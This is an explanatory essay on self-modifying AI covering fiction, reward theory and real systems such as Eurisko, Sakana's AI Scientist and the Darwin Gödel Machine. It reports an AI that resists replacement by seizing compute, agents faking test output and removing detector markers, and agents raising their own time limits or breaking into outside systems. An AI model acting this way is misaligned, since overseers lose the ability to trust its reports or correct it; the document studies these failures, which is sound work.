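*Agent 002* (Growiec, 2025) tells the story of a commercial AI assistant that supposedly cares only about satisfying its users. It learns that its maker is training a replacement, Agent 003, and expects that either the replacement or the company will delete it. The assistant doesn't know what it wants, but it recalls reading about the instrumental convergence thesis and decides that it must have the usual instrumental goals. It then seizes the company's computing power to stop the training run.

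Agent 002 has not yet worked out its terminal goal, and does so only near the end, when about a billion people are left alive. Random rewards suit this agent better than they suit the scheduler, because here they represent the agent's uncertainty about what it wants. If it might turn out to prefer any of four futures, and three of them require it to survive, then it will probably need to survive. This reasoning is weak because it assumes that all four are equally likely. Agent 002 had spent its working life pleasing users, which is some evidence about what it wants, but it quickly discounts that evidence.

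Agent 002 also believes that training removed some of its abilities. It is afraid to recover them, because its preferences might change and it might create its "own mortal enemy". It is trying to preserve its goal even though it can't yet say what that goal is. This fear also limits the runaway self-improvement usual in such stories, and Agent 002 gets most of its extra power by copying itself onto more machines and running more threads rather than by becoming a different kind of mind. Because the narrator has read the theory and acts on it, the story illustrates the thesis but doesn't independently support it.

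### The survival agent

An agent can also want power to protect an edit it has already made. Once the scheduler has marked every parcel as on time, vans and drivers no longer affect its reward, but the manager still does, because the manager could notice and restore the scanner records. Ring and Orseau explored this problem by letting the world damage the code of their reward-seeking agent with the delusion box. They argued that, under reasonable assumptions, this agent behaves exactly like a survival agent, whose only task is to keep its code intact. The hedonistic agent that sets its utility to 1 can end up behaving the same way.

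How hard a survival agent works at surviving depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it gets 1 point at every step while it is running, and after each step there is a chance q that someone stops it for good. Its expected total is

1/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

The totals for two values of the discount factor γ come out as follows.

| Chance of being stopped after each step | Total with γ = 0.9 | Total with γ = 0.99 |
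|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 |

Removing the last 1% of risk adds less than a point to the short-sighted agent's total but nearly doubles the far-sighted agent's. A far-sighted survival agent therefore has a reason to keep adding backup generators and spare copies long after it looks safe.

The agent wouldn't necessarily try to take over the city. If trying to take control of the power grid raised the risk of someone stopping it from 1% to 5% at each step, the short-sighted agent's total would fall from 9.2 to 6.9. Passing for an ordinary scheduler might protect it better. At first, the drivers would notice very little except that the routes no longer improved.

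### When a means becomes an end

Suppose the scheduler notices that spare servers have always led to more deliveries. Estimating the benefit each time is slow, so it edits its utility function to award points for spare servers directly. Before the edit, it collected servers only as long as they helped deliver parcels, but now it will collect them even if deliveries fall.

A realistic agent that foresaw this would refuse the edit, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. An agent that misjudges its own edits might accept it, and the misjudgement can be small. Marklund and colleagues show how small it can be. They study rewards that a system learns from people rather than rewards that it edits, but the arithmetic is the same.

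Their example has three states. The common state gives no reward, and each attempt to leave it has only a small chance ε of succeeding. A successful attempt takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

If ε = 1/100 and M = 100, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward for the instrumental goal then changes from −1 to 5, a twentieth of the terminal goal's reward. A circuit now earns 105/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently. By the original reward it earns −1 at every step, the lowest average any behaviour could produce. With these numbers, any new reward above about 1 would have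 the same effect.

Marklund and colleagues call the mistake conflating reward with value. The value V of a state measures how much future reward it leads to, so the instrumental goal has a high value even though being there is unpleasant. In simplified form, the mistaken reward is a mixture of the two,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true reward and β is the degree of conflation. In the example above, β has to be only slightly more than 2% for the agent to park. Their first theorem generalises this. However small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed level, the agent does as badly as possible once M is large enough and ε small enough.

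Systems that learn from people's choices can easily make this mistake. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy, and her assistant concludes that she likes the taste. If people choose based on where each option leads, but the learning method assumes they choose based on immediate reward, the method will learn V instead of r from enough single-step comparisons. Comparisons of longer sequences produce a mixture of the two.

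The trap requires a rewarding state that the agent can't visit often and a stepping stone where it can remain. Servers make a good stepping stone because they can stay in place all year, while a parcel arrives only once. Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for their three-state example. They expect more complicated environments with both features to behave similarly, but they haven't shown this.

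They also use the idea to separate two reasons for avoiding shutdown. In Russell's coffee example, survival is a means to fetching the coffee. But suppose the firm wants the scheduler to shut itself down, and the scheduler learns to value steps toward shutdown, such as archiving its files or handing over accounts. If it gets points for these steps, shutting down would end the points, so it could go on archiving files indefinitely while always appearing to be about to shut down.

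### Code from a system that wants nothing

All these agents have goals of some kind before they seek resources. Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is a thought experiment about a language model with no goals, no memory between calls and about ten seconds' worth of human thought in each call. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns.

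The model has learned to give good answers, and it has learned roughly that language models can write simple programs. A program that tries many ideas is a good answer, so the model gives one, without any hidden motive. It has no information about how its owner runs it, so the command it gives for calling itself is a guess.

The sensible owner doesn't run the program, but Veedrac imagines what might happen if they did. The program could crash, or order a dozen boxes of paperclips. Or one of the calls could return a note that the effort is badly coordinated, with a suggestion to keep track of the time remaining. Acting on this suggestion means rebuilding the program that made the call, so the new version can change its own structure. Later calls find other computers through commands in the owner's history file, and one branch starts recording results in a database, becomes better organised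 than the others and shuts them down.

The model's weights never change, but the calls rewrite the scaffold around it. This is still self-modification, because the growing collection of programs modifies itself. Taking over more computers helps the collection look for paperclips, much as P-1 used its mainframes to find more.

The chain can break at many points. If each new program works 95% of the time and the scenario needs 50 in a row, the chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Veedrac answers that only one branch has to survive. With a hundred independent branches, at least one almost certainly would. But branches from the same model will tend to share the same errors. The script in the essay also misspells the variable that holds each idea, presumably by accident, so it would send the model a blank and ask for code to implement it. That error would have stopped all hundred branches.

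One reader on the Alignment Forum, commenting on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, objected to treating agency and optimization power as independent, and thought the essay presented an intuition as an argument. The essay's scenario partly supports the objection, since the collection of programs becomes dangerous at about the point where it starts to coordinate and plan. Veedrac accepts that it would probably be an agent by then. This leaves a narrower and more plausible claim, that checking whether a model wants anything isn't enough to establish what will happen when someone runs its output.

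### When the agent stops

A satisfied agent may also do nothing at all. Marklund and colleagues describe a real program that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a learned reward. It had to cross a ladder to fetch a key. The agent was rewarded for climbing the ladder, so it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It had turned a means into an end, as the scheduler did with its servers. Unlike the scheduler, it had nothing more to gain once it reached the top rung, and nobody was trying to take the rung away.

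Agent 002 comes close to the same fate. After its victory, it wonders whether it has instincts that something could exploit, and makes a note to work on narcotics for AI in its spare time. If it had found them a few years earlier, Agent 003 would probably have replaced it without a fight, but by now everyone who might have interrupted it has already lost.

Whether an agent that has edited its own utility function resists being switched off can depend on an easily overlooked detail, how the function scores time spent switched off. Suppose two schedulers both rewrite their utility functions to return 1. The first one's function scores only the days on which the scheduler runs, so a day spent switched off counts as 0 and the scheduler has a reason to guard its power supply. The second one's function counts every future day as 1 whether or not the computer is on, so the scheduler has no reason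 to do anything, even if the manager comes to restore last week's code. Reinforcement learning normally works the first way, because rewards stop when a run ends. But if each step carries a small penalty instead, the agent has a reason to end the run early.

The agent must also still be able to plan. A scheduler that deletes its planning code to save memory can't defend itself, however much defending itself would raise its score. Extra resources must still be useful to the agent as well. The scheduler that counts spare servers can always raise its score by getting another, but the one that has faked its scans needs only enough resources to keep the manager away from the records. Deducting half a point for every server the scheduler uses would make it give back any that add less than half a point, provided the deduction is in code it can't edit.

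## Programs that have edited their own code

Keeping a score safe from the program it measures became a practical problem in the early 1980s, with one of the first programs to rewrite large parts of itself. Its maker solved the problem by preventing the program from changing a small part of its code.

### Eurisko

In *EURISKO* (1983), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described a program that made discoveries in eight subjects, including number theory, circuit design and a war game. Eurisko applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". Lenat also wanted it to discover new heuristics, since these would make it better at discovering everything else.

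Eurisko could edit almost every part of itself. It stored each heuristic as a record with dozens of labelled slots, in the same format as its records of numbers or warships, so one heuristic could rewrite another. The loop that chose its next task and about half of its functions were also stored in this format. Each record had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which rose or fell with its usefulness.

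Lenat adopted this format because of an earlier failure. His previous program, AM, made small changes to code in the programming language Lisp and often produced useful mathematics, because Lisp is closely related to mathematics. When he applied the same kinds of changes to heuristics, they almost always produced useless rules. Slots helped because they specified what sort of code belonged in each place, what it was for and how long it should take to run. Lenat reported that edits to these small pieces nearly always made sense, while edits to a large block of ordinary code almost never did.

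Eurisko once edited a heuristic called H12, which had a quick first test of whether it might apply. The test required several conditions to hold together. Because H12 had been successful, another heuristic led Eurisko to generalise it by replacing the "and" between the conditions with "or". The new version passed the test much more often but was relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules were probably too broad, so Eurisko gave each one only some chance of being followed and recorded the results. The rule about "and" survived, along with a variant of one other.

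These improvements fed back into the program, but slowly. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts. Of these, 11 were valuable new heuristics and 7 were useful new kinds of slot, so it found roughly one aid to further discovery every 28 hours. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to the mathematics it was studying.

Eurisko did better at the war game *Traveller*, in which players spend a trillion credits designing a fleet of spaceships. It won the American national tournament in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own*, the program reached its first winning design after about 10,000 simulated battles. Many of its ideas exploited loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next power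 of ten below it, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left 100, still enough, after the first hit.

Each morning, after Eurisko had run for about 12 hours, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won without the other.

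### The rule that took credit

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see why it was so good. After monitoring it closely, they found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This is close to wireheading, because H59 changed the record that determined its score without doing the work. But nothing suggests that H59 wanted credit. Eurisko produced many heuristics and favoured those with high scores, so a heuristic that happened to write its name in the right place would do well.

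Eurisko's heuristics could have edited any safeguard added to the code they had access to, so Lenat's group created a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system couldn't change. Yudkowsky later called this kind of code a protected level, and he expected self-improvement to become explosive without one. In Eurisko's case, however, full write access had made the program's scores unreliable, so removing some of that access probably helped it to improve.

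Another heuristic rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed Eurisko to delete them. It was machine-made itself, and by luck it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted. If there had been 100 machine-made heuristics and Eurisko had deleted them in random order, on average about half would have gone before this one.

Lenat had originally put the control loop into editable records so that Eurisko could improve it, but he wrote that these edits "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor knowledge of programming and of learning. Its edits to ordinary Lisp code were only a little better. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, which checks whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, which checks whether two objects have the same contents. Eurisko found that EQ could often replace EQUAL and began making the change in its own code. This occasionally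 helped, but many of the replacements caused bugs. If the scheduler replaced EQUAL with EQ, it would stop recognising two separate copies of an address as the same address.

Much of this account depends on Lenat's word. According to LessWrong, neither the code nor a technical specification was available until his death in 2023, so for forty years other researchers couldn't rerun Eurisko to see how much of its success was due to his morning reviews. His account of the failures seems more reliable than his account of the successes, since he had little reason to make up a story about a rule that cheated.

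### A research program that extended its deadline

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a language model with supporting software that let it propose a research idea, write and run the experiments, and draft a paper. The model could edit the script that ran its experiments. In one run, it added a command that made the script launch itself again, so the number of running copies kept growing. In another, when its experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster.

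The time limit was meant to constrain the experiment, but it was also a line of code that the model could edit to get a finished result. Changing a number is usually much easier than speeding up a program. The model's makers probably thought of these as different kinds of edit, but its permissions allowed both.

The self-starting script shows how quickly a small edit can get out of control. If every running copy starts another each round, the number of copies doubles, and a single script becomes over a million after 20 rounds. If only the newest copy starts another, the number grows by just one each round. The doubling can happen even if the model has no goal of spreading, whereas P-1's programmer told it to spread.

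Both incidents were easy to detect because a runaway script soon overloads a computer. The usual precaution is to run such code in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and machines a program can reach, and to enforce the time limit from outside the sandbox. Researchers took these precautions with a more ambitious system the following year.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is worth making. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system produces altered versions of a coding agent, measures how well each one solves programming problems, and keeps those that still work.

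The agents can edit the Python scaffold around their language model, but not the outer program that selects and stores agents. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files.

The outer program begins each round by choosing a parent from its archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring. In a simplified version, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that scores 40% and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.40/5 = 0.08, while one that scores 20% and has none gets 0.20, so the weaker agent is two and a half times as likely to be chosen.

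The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into a copy of its code. The outer program tests the new agent on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, then tests those that pass on another 50. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents are tested on 200 tasks in total. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

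After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real faults in existing Python software. On Polyglot, which has shorter exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful edits were fairly ordinary. They let the agents view a file by line, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one.

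The Polyglot result also shows how testing can flatter an edit. On the 50 tasks that the system used during its search, the best agent scored 38.0%, about seven points more than on the full benchmark, although the first agent scored almost the same on both. One likely reason is that picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. For an agent that really solves 31% of problems, the standard deviation of its score on 50 random tasks is

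√(0.31 × 0.69/50) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. About one such agent in six would score 38% or more by chance. An agent that kept whichever edit scored best would therefore regularly overestimate its own progress. Chance can't explain most of the rise on SWE-bench, though, because 30 points is far more than the noise in 200 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the self-editing and the archive mattered. In one comparison, the original agent made every edit, so the editor never improved. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. In another, the system kept only its latest working version, and a bad edit made later improvements harder. With the full archive, the system could return to an older agent or build on one whose score had dropped. Scores dropped twice along the line of agents that led to the best one.

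The improvements mostly carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude model used in the search, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best one scored 59.5%. An agent that had developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. Agents that had developed on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%, so some of their improvements were probably specific to short exercises.

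This is a real program that gets better at editing itself, but it began well below what people had already achieved. On SWE-bench, the final agent was comparable to the best open-source agent that the benchmark's team had been able to reproduce, and worse than the best commercial ones. The experiment shows that the process can rediscover a good deal of human engineering, but not that it would keep improving beyond that. The fixed model also limits the gains from better tools.

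The design also assumes that an agent that solves more problems will be better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues found that this is often untrue. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), they instead judge an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 40% and its descendants score 41% and 42%, while another scores 35% and its descendants score 50% and 55%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would rate the first agent higher, even though the second produced better descendants.

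### Faked tests

Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents reported running tests that they had never run. They wrote text that looked like the testing tool's output, showing that the tests had passed, without calling the tool. The false log then became part of the agent's input for its next step, so the agent continued as if its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues tried using the system to fix this problem. They wrote a detector that relied on markers the real tools left in the log, and rewarded agents for faking less. One agent got a perfect result by removing the markers, so that the detector had nothing to find, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The researchers caught this by looking through the archive, which records every change to every agent.

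Lenat's repair would not have been enough here. The agent could edit the code that produced the detector's evidence without touching the detector, so that code needed protection too. In the same way, locking the depot manager's audit program wouldn't help if the scheduler still printed the receipts that the program checks.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. The missing markers are consistent with that, because a search that keeps high-scoring agents will keep one that scores well by breaking the detector, whatever the reason for the edit. The missing markers are also a small example of how a problem the researchers warned about could start. If a benchmark leaves out something important, they wrote, repeated self-editing could make the resulting misalignment worse.

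The archive worked as a safeguard because each new agent had to wait for a test and left a record. Some other designs shorten that wait. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* lists the Gödel Agent, which uses "monkey patching" to replace parts of a program while it is running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools in the middle of a task. Such agents can adapt to the current problem, but people have less opportunity to examine the new version before it acts.

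### Agents that become less safe as they learn

An agent can change how it behaves without rewriting its source code, by saving notes about past work, building up a collection of tools, or training on examples it has generated. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's own updates change its behavior in ways its makers didn't intend. This can happen without anyone attacking the agent. In ordinary fine-tuning, engineers choose the training examples and can add some about safety, but an agent that updates itself learns mostly from material its own activity produces.

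The study looked at several kinds of update. For weights, the researchers compared how well an agent kept to its safety training before and after it updated itself. For tools, they tested whether agents created risks by writing and reusing tools, and whether they rejected appealing but malicious tools found on the internet. The researchers found that agents could become less safe as they made these updates.

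Suppose a driver has a new phone, so the scheduler writes a tool that emails the day's full list of stops. A week later a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The request looks similar, so the scheduler reuses the tool and sends the customer the names and addresses of everyone on the route. The tool works as it did before, but the scheduler was wrong to treat it as safe to use for a customer because it had been safe to use for a driver.

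*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later technical report, ran tests of both tools and memory. In the memory tests, the agent stores past interactions that received good feedback. When a new request comes in, it retrieves the stored ones that are most similar in meaning and uses them as a guide. Programs usually measure similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers, a and b, and computing

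a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is close to 1 when the texts are about similar things. It says nothing about whether the earlier answer was a good idea.

Feedback can mislead an agent when harms appear later than praise. Customers might give a delivery scheduler five stars for letting drivers leave parcels in an unlocked shed, since nobody has to wait at home. The ratings arrive that evening, but reports of theft take a week and go to another department. After a few months, the scheduler's memory contains hundreds of shed deliveries recorded as successes, and it then has a driver leave someone's medicine in a shed. This is value drift without any change to the scheduler's code, weights or written goal.

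The researchers compared the attack success rate of the same models with and without this accumulated memory. The rate is the share of all requests that get an unsafe response. If a model gives 10 unsafe answers to 200 requests without the memory and 40 with it, the rate rises from 5% to 20%. The name is slightly misleading here, because the memory can raise the rate even if nobody planned an attack.

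A higher rate might not be due to praise, because adding any long text to a model's instructions can change its answers. The most informative comparison would be with an equally long memory of randomly chosen past interactions. If the rate rose only with the praised interactions, selecting for praise would be the likely cause, and a firm could then fix the problem by changing which interactions the agent saves.

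Some of these updates are also much easier to reverse than others. The courier firm could clear the scheduler's memory or delete a bad tool, and the old behaviour should return. If the scheduler had trained on its own successes, the firm would need to restore a copy of the old weights, and would lose anything useful the scheduler had learned since.

### How much AI research AI now does

AI companies also use their current models to help build the next ones. This is closer to Good's machine that designs other machines than to a program that edits itself, because a model can write code for its successor and run experiments on it while its own weights stay the same. At the companies that have published figures, people still decide what to build and whether to release it.

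Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases and is not enough to measure or forecast the extent of automated research.

A common measure is the share of code that a model writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put this at more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. But the share of code is a poor guide to the speed of research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* notes that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

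In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which rates research tasks from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

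IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The grader was therefore a version of the system under study, a little like the self-grading arrangement that Africa and Ting tested. Anthropic had no evident reason to train the grader to inflate this score, but the grader could still make the same mistakes as Claude about what Claude had done. Small grading errors can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, though the rise might partly reflect how the grader applied the phrase "most of a task".

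The number of agents also limits how closely people can watch them. Raj reports that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. Automated monitors check every action, and in August they blocked about one in 47,000. They also flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Nobody could go through the work of 30,000 agents every morning, as Lenat could with Eurisko's, so the supervision depends heavily on other programs.

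People still have a lot to do. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's statement that its agents' working hours passed those of its staff in March 2026. Yet the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person's instruction, approval or answer. Setting up and supervising AI systems also grew from 10% of staff's interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

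OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reported that by the company's own measurements it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

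OpenAI also said that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They used that power in the summer to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run. Over the following week, computing power for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. So people could stop a particular line of work quite effectively, but total research computing barely changed.

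### Whether the work is speeding up

The recursive self-improvement argument depends more on whether the time between model generations shrinks than on who does the work. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. An outside review two months later reached a somewhat different result.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate, based on the company's index of benchmark scores, that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as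 before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range, which allows for other kinds of error, was 1.3 to 3.

The two findings are compatible. A doubling is well inside METR's range, but so are clearly lower values. METR's estimate also applies to October, after Anthropic's statement, and a pace that had only recently doubled wouldn't count as sustained. But the review makes it hard to believe that there has been no acceleration.

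METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, and found that growth in computing power didn't explain it. On a simple reading, the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate, and without AI's share of that increase, Anthropic would have been working only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Some employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls in October, a few thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. This can be true of their own tasks without the company moving 12 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if AI sped up 52% of the work by a factor of 12 and left the rest unchanged, the whole would speed up by

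1/(0.48 + 0.52/12) ≈ 1.9.

The calculation shows why people doing the work might sincerely report a far larger change than appears in the results, but it isn't evidence that the real share is 52%.

The estimate may be too high. According to Diario Popular, METR warned that its index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, on which models may have improved more than on other tasks, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also prove too low as a guide to the future if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again. METR found that, for now, staff use the models mainly as assistants. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

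Outsiders can't check much of this because the version Anthropic published omits most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR said readers would have to rely on its judgement more than usual. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to verify, but said explaining exactly what caused the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

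## What the stories can and cannot show

A novelist decides what an invented machine does, so the machine's behaviour isn't an observation. METR, by contrast, measured Anthropic's pace, so it could attach a margin of error to its estimate. Stories can still support an argument about self-editing machines, much as thought experiments do in philosophy.

### What a story can establish

A story can expose a missing premise. The claim that a more accurate forecaster will produce a better timetable needs the further premise that nobody relied on the errors, and in the courier story the drivers relied on them for their lunch. The firm doesn't have to exist for this objection to work, because anyone can check that the premise was missing.

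One invented case can also refute a claim that something never happens. In Demski's Predict-O-Matic story, a machine whose only goal is accurate prediction has a reason to influence people, because some forecasts make themselves true. This is enough to refute the claim that such a machine would have no reason to do so, though it doesn't show how often this would happen.

The case has to be coherent, though, and a writer can easily hide a step that doesn't work. Bender's universe-sized processor couldn't work, but that doesn't make his scenes any less funny. The self-fulfilling forecast is convincing because the arithmetic about sold-out delivery slots is correct, and it would be correct without the story. The story makes the mechanism concrete enough for someone to think of doing the arithmetic.

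### Generalising from fictional evidence

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky, who invented several of the field's parables, objects to starting discussions of advanced AI from films. He says people treat *The Terminator* as a precedent, as if its events had happened on some other planet, though he accepts that hardly anyone takes it for a prophecy. When they hear "suppose we build a very smart AI", they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in the film.

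A novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a plot needs ten developments, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole plot has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening, even though every chapter seems plausible.

Yudkowsky also makes the point in terms of information. Picking one possibility out of 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits of evidence, equivalent to the answers to 100 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The first 98 bits narrow the possibilities to four. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will resemble *The Matrix* has skipped those 98 bits, which are nearly all the evidence needed.

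Yudkowsky caught himself making a related mistake. In a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had advanced technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of a man who didn't exist. The dispute over whether Peer's exoself picks his vocations at random has the same weakness as evidence about real machines.

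This seems to rule out counting stories as evidence of what AI will do, but it is less damaging to a story whose argument still holds when the characters change. Gandhi and his pill are fiction, but the reasoning would be the same if a chess program took Gandhi's place. Yudkowsky evidently sees some use in invented cases, since he later helped write the story of Sable. But he thought the worst effect of borrowed scenarios was that they stop people from imagining their own, and extracting the argument from a story doesn't solve that problem.

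### What makes a good plot

Suppose that out of every 1,000 self-edits, one causes a disaster, 500 cause ordinary bugs, and the rest do roughly what the programmer wanted. Novelists will mostly write about the disaster. Someone who reads twenty of their novels will see twenty disasters but learn nothing about how often self-edits cause them.

Some kinds of disaster also suit plots better than others. A sudden awakening is easier to dramatise than slow value drift, which has no obvious climax, and one machine is easier to follow than 30,000 agents. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which drew on workshops with more than 150 experts, suggests that fictional AIs so often look human because people take themselves as the model of intelligence, the machines usually do human jobs, and film and television need bodies on screen.

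Stories about self-editing partly avoid this habit, since P-1, HQU and Prime Intellect all run on ordinary computers or blocks of silicon. The AIs in these stories are more human in their motives than in their hardware. P-1 compares its drives to hunger and fear, and Agent 002 is afraid of what it might become.

Storytellers in different cultures choose different plots. The Royal Society's press release for the same project, titled *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories with Japanese fiction, where an AI is more often a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon. Engineers in Japan and the West work with much the same computers, so the difference presumably comes from the storytellers and their audiences.

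Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study AI narratives at Cambridge, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sorted the themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope of living much longer goes with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope of freedom from work goes with the fear of becoming redundant. An AI that satisfies every desire might leave people with no need for one another, and an AI that gives its owners power might rise up against them. The hope and the fear in each pair differ largely in whether people stay in control.

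*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people to see how far the British public shared these ideas. About 44% had heard the idea behind the uprising stories, and 30% thought it likely to come true, against 16% who thought it unlikely. But the survey's wording was only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which someone could believe without expecting a rebellion. A quarter of those who answered a question about how they would describe AI to a friend mentioned robots.

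The survey can't show that films led people to describe AI as robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction in their answers, which Cave and colleagues considered too few for any conclusion. News reports and advertisements also use pictures of robots. The survey predates ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every day might describe it differently.

### Four assumptions beside current practice

The habits of fiction are easiest to see next to the programs that have really edited themselves.

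| Question | Common answer in the stories | Practice so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does the machine understand its own code? | Yes, soon after it gains access | Partly for ordinary code, hardly at all for a network's weights |
| Does it edit itself or build a successor? | It edits itself | Agents edit their scaffolds, and companies train new models with AI help |
| Is the change sudden? | It takes minutes or a night | It takes weeks or months |
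| Who approves it? | The machine | Usually a fixed test or a person |

The stories differ most from practice in how well the machine understands itself. Even Eurisko, which worked on ordinary code, couldn't edit its own control loop without causing bugs. A machine that doesn't understand itself is less likely to improve dramatically overnight and more likely to delete something it needs. *Tinker* is closer to practice, because its narrator has to train itself before it can follow its own simulators.

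*AI 2027* portrays successors more realistically than most of the stories, since each of its systems helps to build the next. Its progress is much faster than any so far, but far slower than HQU's, which takes a single night. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in a year, the change was fast for an industry but still left time for an outside review.

The stories may be less wrong about human approval than the table suggests. Nobody approved the AI Scientist's attempt to extend its time limit, and people at Anthropic approve a shrinking share of individual steps.

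### How a story could influence a machine

Even if these stories are inaccurate, a language model might learn from them how an AI behaves, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text, including novels about machines that turn on their makers. Gwern's HQU does something like this when it reads about Clippy.

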